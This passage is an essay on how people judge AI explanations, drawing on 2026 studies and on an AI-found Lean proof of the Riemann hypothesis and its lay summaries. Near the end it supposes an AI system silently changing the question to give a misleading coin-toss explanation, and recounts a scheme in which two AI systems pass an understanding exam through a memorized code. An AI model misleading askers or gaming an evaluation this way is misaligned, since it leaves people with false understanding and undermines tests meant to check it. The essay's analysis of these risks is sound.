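Results were much better in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 per cent, which is better than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, the explanations raised the share of people who found the right answer from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. A written argument may be easier to check against a written question than against a set of pictures. But the experiments also used different AIs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet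 for the pictures and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models turn SHAP figures for an electricity forecast into prose, and used language models as the readers. The prose raised the readers' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks, and the confidence came from the presence of a text rather than its content. Because the readers were language models, the result is only a reason to run the same test with people.

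### Arguments for and against

An explanation usually supports the answer it accompanies. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested giving people arguments against the answer as well. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and showed them answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

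| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations really help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest. Each person judged four wrong answers, so each group made about a hundred such judgements. Between groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about seven percentage points, which is also the difference between the group that saw no explanation and the group that saw both sides. One-sided explanations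 raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4, so they seem to have helped people somewhat too.

People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful most often, in 83 per cent of cases, although the group shown those arguments accepted the most wrong answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who judged factual claims with an AI's help reported using its explanations 48 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong and 56 per cent when it was right. One participant described spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

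Readers could also check an answer against its sources, and many AI search tools now link to them. According to the review of earlier research in *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations and links can reduce people's reliance on wrong answers, although few people examine the evidence behind the links.

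## A machine-found proof: short accounts the reader cannot check

A link to a source helps only readers who can judge the source. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These checks establish that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to know why it is true has to rely on much shorter accounts that no computer has checked.

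### What the theorem states

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and because of this the sum equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

The function therefore carries information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The theorem is that all its other zeros have real part ½, so they lie on a single vertical line.

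A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is less than √x × log x ÷ (8π) once x reaches 2,657.

| Numbers up to | Predicted primes | Actual primes | Error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,246 | 1,229 | 17 | 37 |
| 1 million | 78,628 | 78,498 | 130 | 550 |
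| 1 billion | 50,849,235 | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | 26,075 |

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, tells general readers that the distribution of primes "never strays too far from that expected pattern". The sentence is true but omits how far the distribution can stray. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the percentage error shrinks towards zero, so a reader can't tell from the sentence what the new theorem adds.

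### What the computers checked

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two that are formally proven never to accept a false proof.

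On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same statements and passed every check.

A person still has to read the statement, which is the subject of Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. In Lean, the statement is that every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Without the exception for negative even numbers, it would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it about −0.977. Had that value been 0, the statement would have been false without this exception, for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. If a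 similar mistake had made the statement trivially true, the checkers would have accepted a proof of it.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an ordinary proof gives people reasons that don't depend on trusting anybody, because in principle they can go through it alone. That matters more to mathematicians than to everyone else, since most people could never have followed an ordinary proof of this theorem. Some of them can run a checker, however. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes running one on an earlier batch of OpenAI's formal proofs without understanding any of them.

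### Three sentences or 265 pages

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, condenses the argument to three sentences. In simpler terms, the steps are:

1. Add up the primes with certain weights and subtract the expected total. Over long stretches of numbers, the remainder stays below a ceiling that grows only slightly faster than √x.
2. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the remainder, and the wave's height grows like x raised to the zero's real part. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like x^0.6, which would eventually break through a ceiling that grows like x^0.51. No zero can therefore have a real part above ½.
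3. Apart from the negative even numbers, zeros come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6. Step 2 has excluded the partner, so all these zeros lie on the line.

(The full argument also has to make sure that other waves don't hide the one in step 2.)

Mathematicians already understood the second and third steps well. The difficulty is in the ceiling, for which the three-sentence account only lists tools, such as chains of about √x "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, traces the idea to a method due to Stepanov, which had proved a similar theorem for certain curves using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing, and the chain of theta lifts imitates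 it. A reader learns from this what the chain is for, but not why it works.

Rubinstein's much longer guide, 265 pages written with the help of three AI systems, has the same gap. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality much like the ceiling, but that inequality depends on thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) offers a short derivation but states in the abstract that the key arithmetic bound is "not derived here". According to Maier, on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalized mathematics, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

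Other accounts distort the subject. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an explanation written by the model Claude Fable 5.2. It opens with a point climbing the vertical line while the value of the zeta function repeatedly loops back to zero. The caption calls this "the whole hypothesis in one picture". But a picture of the line can only show zeros that are on it, and the hypothesis is that there are none elsewhere. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, so the curve would keep returning to zero even if the hypothesis were false. A later chapter of the site covers the zeros, but a reader who stops at the caption will mistake Hardy's theorem for the hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, captions a similar curve more carefully, as passing through zero "once for each zero of ζ on the critical line".

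In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. The comparison may partly describe how Claude looked for a proof, but it leaves out the idea of imitating Stepanov's method. It could also lead readers to think the theorem is true because a computer checked an enormous number of cases.

Even a simple page count was reported wrongly. Alpöge wrote that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Maier repeated the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Readers could not correct the figure because Alpöge had not published the document.

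Mathematicians have had little incentive to write better explanations. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving a good "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received. That might produce better short accounts, but a lay reader would still have to take an expert's word for which ones are good.

### How a misleading answer could pass each rule

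The accounts of simplification in earlier sections suggest that a short answer should stay within a margin of error, suit the asker's purpose, distort only what makes no difference, or agree with a more accurate account. An asker who knows nothing about the proof can't apply any of these rules alone, because the answerer decides how to count errors, guesses the purpose, identifies what makes a difference and supplies the more accurate account.

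Two of the proof's 175,187 files contain the statements of the theorems. If an AI system described every file and got only those two wrong, 99.999 per cent of its descriptions would be accurate, but it would have described a proof of something else.

"The generalized Riemann hypothesis has been proved" is adequate for someone following the news. Maier notes that the proof covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and that mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about broader families. The answer would wrongly reassure a mathematician whose own result depends on the broader claim. If the system assumed this person was a newspaper reader, its answer was adequate for the purpose it had assumed.

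Under Strevens's rule, an answerer could change the question without saying so. Suppose someone asks why the hypothesis is true, and the system replies that primes turn up like heads in coin tosses. The surplus of heads over tails in x tosses is typically about √x, so the remainder stays under the ceiling, and the hypothesis follows. Primes are not random, and the proof does not get its ceiling from coin tosses. But the system could claim to be explaining only why the ceiling implies the hypothesis. The origin of the ceiling makes no difference to that question, so the rule permits the coin-toss explanation. The asker, who wanted to know where the ceiling comes from, has no reason to suspect that the question has changed.

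The coin story also passes the rule drawn from Sullivan and Khalifa, which requires that a more accurate account support the same conclusion. Such an account always exists for a proved theorem, so any easy story that ends with "so the hypothesis is true" would pass. Sullivan and Khalifa would dismiss a silly story, but an asker may be unable to tell it from a good one. A stricter rule could require support for every step, but the asker would then need to understand the longer account, which the short one was meant to spare them.

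### An examination for the asker

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *True understanding comes from passing exams*, proposes judging an explanation by what people can do after hearing it. He is worried about statements that are true but misleading, such as "If you implement this strategy, the incidence of cancer will go down", when the reason is that everybody will be dead. His test uses two AI systems:

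1. Somebody assembles an enormous set of yes-or-no questions. On what both systems know at the start, each question is about equally likely to have either answer. The set also contains the negation of every question, so always answering "no" is right only half the time.
2. The first system receives new evidence and explains what it has learned to a person.
3. A question comes up at random. The second system puts it into words that the person can understand. It has seen neither the new evidence nor the conversation, so it can't give the answer away.
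4. The person answers, and both systems earn a reward if the answer is right.

The set is too large for anyone to memorize the answers. The examination doesn't have to follow every explanation, because the first system can't predict which ones it will follow.

A single correct answer is weak evidence, since a guess is right half the time. If a hundred people hear the same explanation and each answers one question, guessing will give more than 60 correct answers in only about one in fifty such trials.

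Such a test could show that the caption in Dunn's account is misleading. One question might be whether the curve would still keep returning to zero if the hypothesis were false. The answer is yes, but someone who took the caption literally would say no. Somebody has to think of that question first, just as somebody has to think to ask whether anyone survives the cancer treatment. Hardly anyone yet knows enough about the ceiling to write good questions about it. A computer could generate millions of questions from the Lean code, such as which lemmas depend on which others, but a person might learn to answer these from patterns in the file names without understanding why the ceiling holds.

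A commenter on Armstrong's proposal found another way to pass without understanding. The first system could have the person memorize a coded string as a row of imagined objects. The second would then turn each difficult question into something like "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm color?" Armstrong conceded that this could work but thought it would be fragile, because both systems would need to know the exact code. He left open whether memorized data would do better than understanding on a billion or more questions.

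The 2026 experiments by Cohen and colleagues resemble part of this test. Explanations helped people with law-school questions but not with picture puzzles. But those people answered the same question that the AI had explained. Armstrong's test would ask them a new question, which makes it harder to pass by simply believing the AI.

### Asking what was simplified

A language model can compress a large subject into a paragraph in many ways, and the reader sees only the one it produced. A parent who simplifies something for a child has the same freedom, and may mean well but misjudge what the child will need to know later. Even someone who could read the parent's thoughts would find no sign of deceit. The same is true of most conversations between people, but people usually understand how another person sees the world better than how a language model represents it.

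One remedy is for the system to disclose its simplifications. An interface could automatically prompt the model to list any simplifications it made and anything else the reader should look at, then show the reply in small type beside the answer. Most people would probably ignore the note, but some would read it when the answer mattered.

Accounts of the Riemann proof show how much such notes can differ. Zador warns readers that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the analysis. His warning is honest, but it applies equally to every sentence of his account. Holtz's note is more useful because it identifies the missing step. A lay reader won't know what a "signed finite-place contribution" is, but can understand that the derivation is incomplete without it.

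Disclosure depends on the answerer knowing about a simplification and being willing to admit it. AI companies' honesty rules would forbid a model to hide one deliberately, but a model that had misunderstood the proof or misjudged the asker would not know there was anything to disclose. If Claude mistook the picture of the vertical line for the whole hypothesis, asking it what it had simplified might not have produced a correction.

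### Asking for more detail

A reader can also ask for the detail behind any sentence. On most subjects this only produces more prose, but for the Riemann proof it can lead to code that a computer has checked. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* links every step to the Lean source, so an invented step would have no matching code.

Computers can certify part of the outline. The guide reports that two kernels have checked, as a separate theorem, that a ceiling of the right kind implies the Riemann hypothesis. The step from the first of the outline's three sentences to the conclusion is therefore as secure as the proof itself. But a checker can't establish that the English describes the Lean correctly. A person can settle that for the final theorem by reading about twenty lines, but the proof behind it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

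Even a rough translation into words is difficult. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* used a classifier to label each file with its field of mathematics, and the labels agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. If two automatic methods disagree that often about a file's field, a link from a sentence to a file is weak evidence that the sentence is right.

More detail does help when readers can judge it. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford put forward a separate proof, written without AI. According to IANS (2026), mathematicians who examined the draft reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. They could do this because they had the argument to read, whereas an asker who sees only a summary has to guess where to look.

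Suppose an AI system describes the proof in fourteen steps, one of which is wrong, and a reader asks for more detail on three steps chosen at random. The chance of picking the wrong one is 3 in 14, or about 21 per cent. If twenty people do this independently, the chance that at least one picks it is above 99 per cent. But people usually question an AI system in private, so they can't compare what they find. Even a reader who picks the wrong step will get a fuller version of the same mistake, and has to know enough to recognize it.
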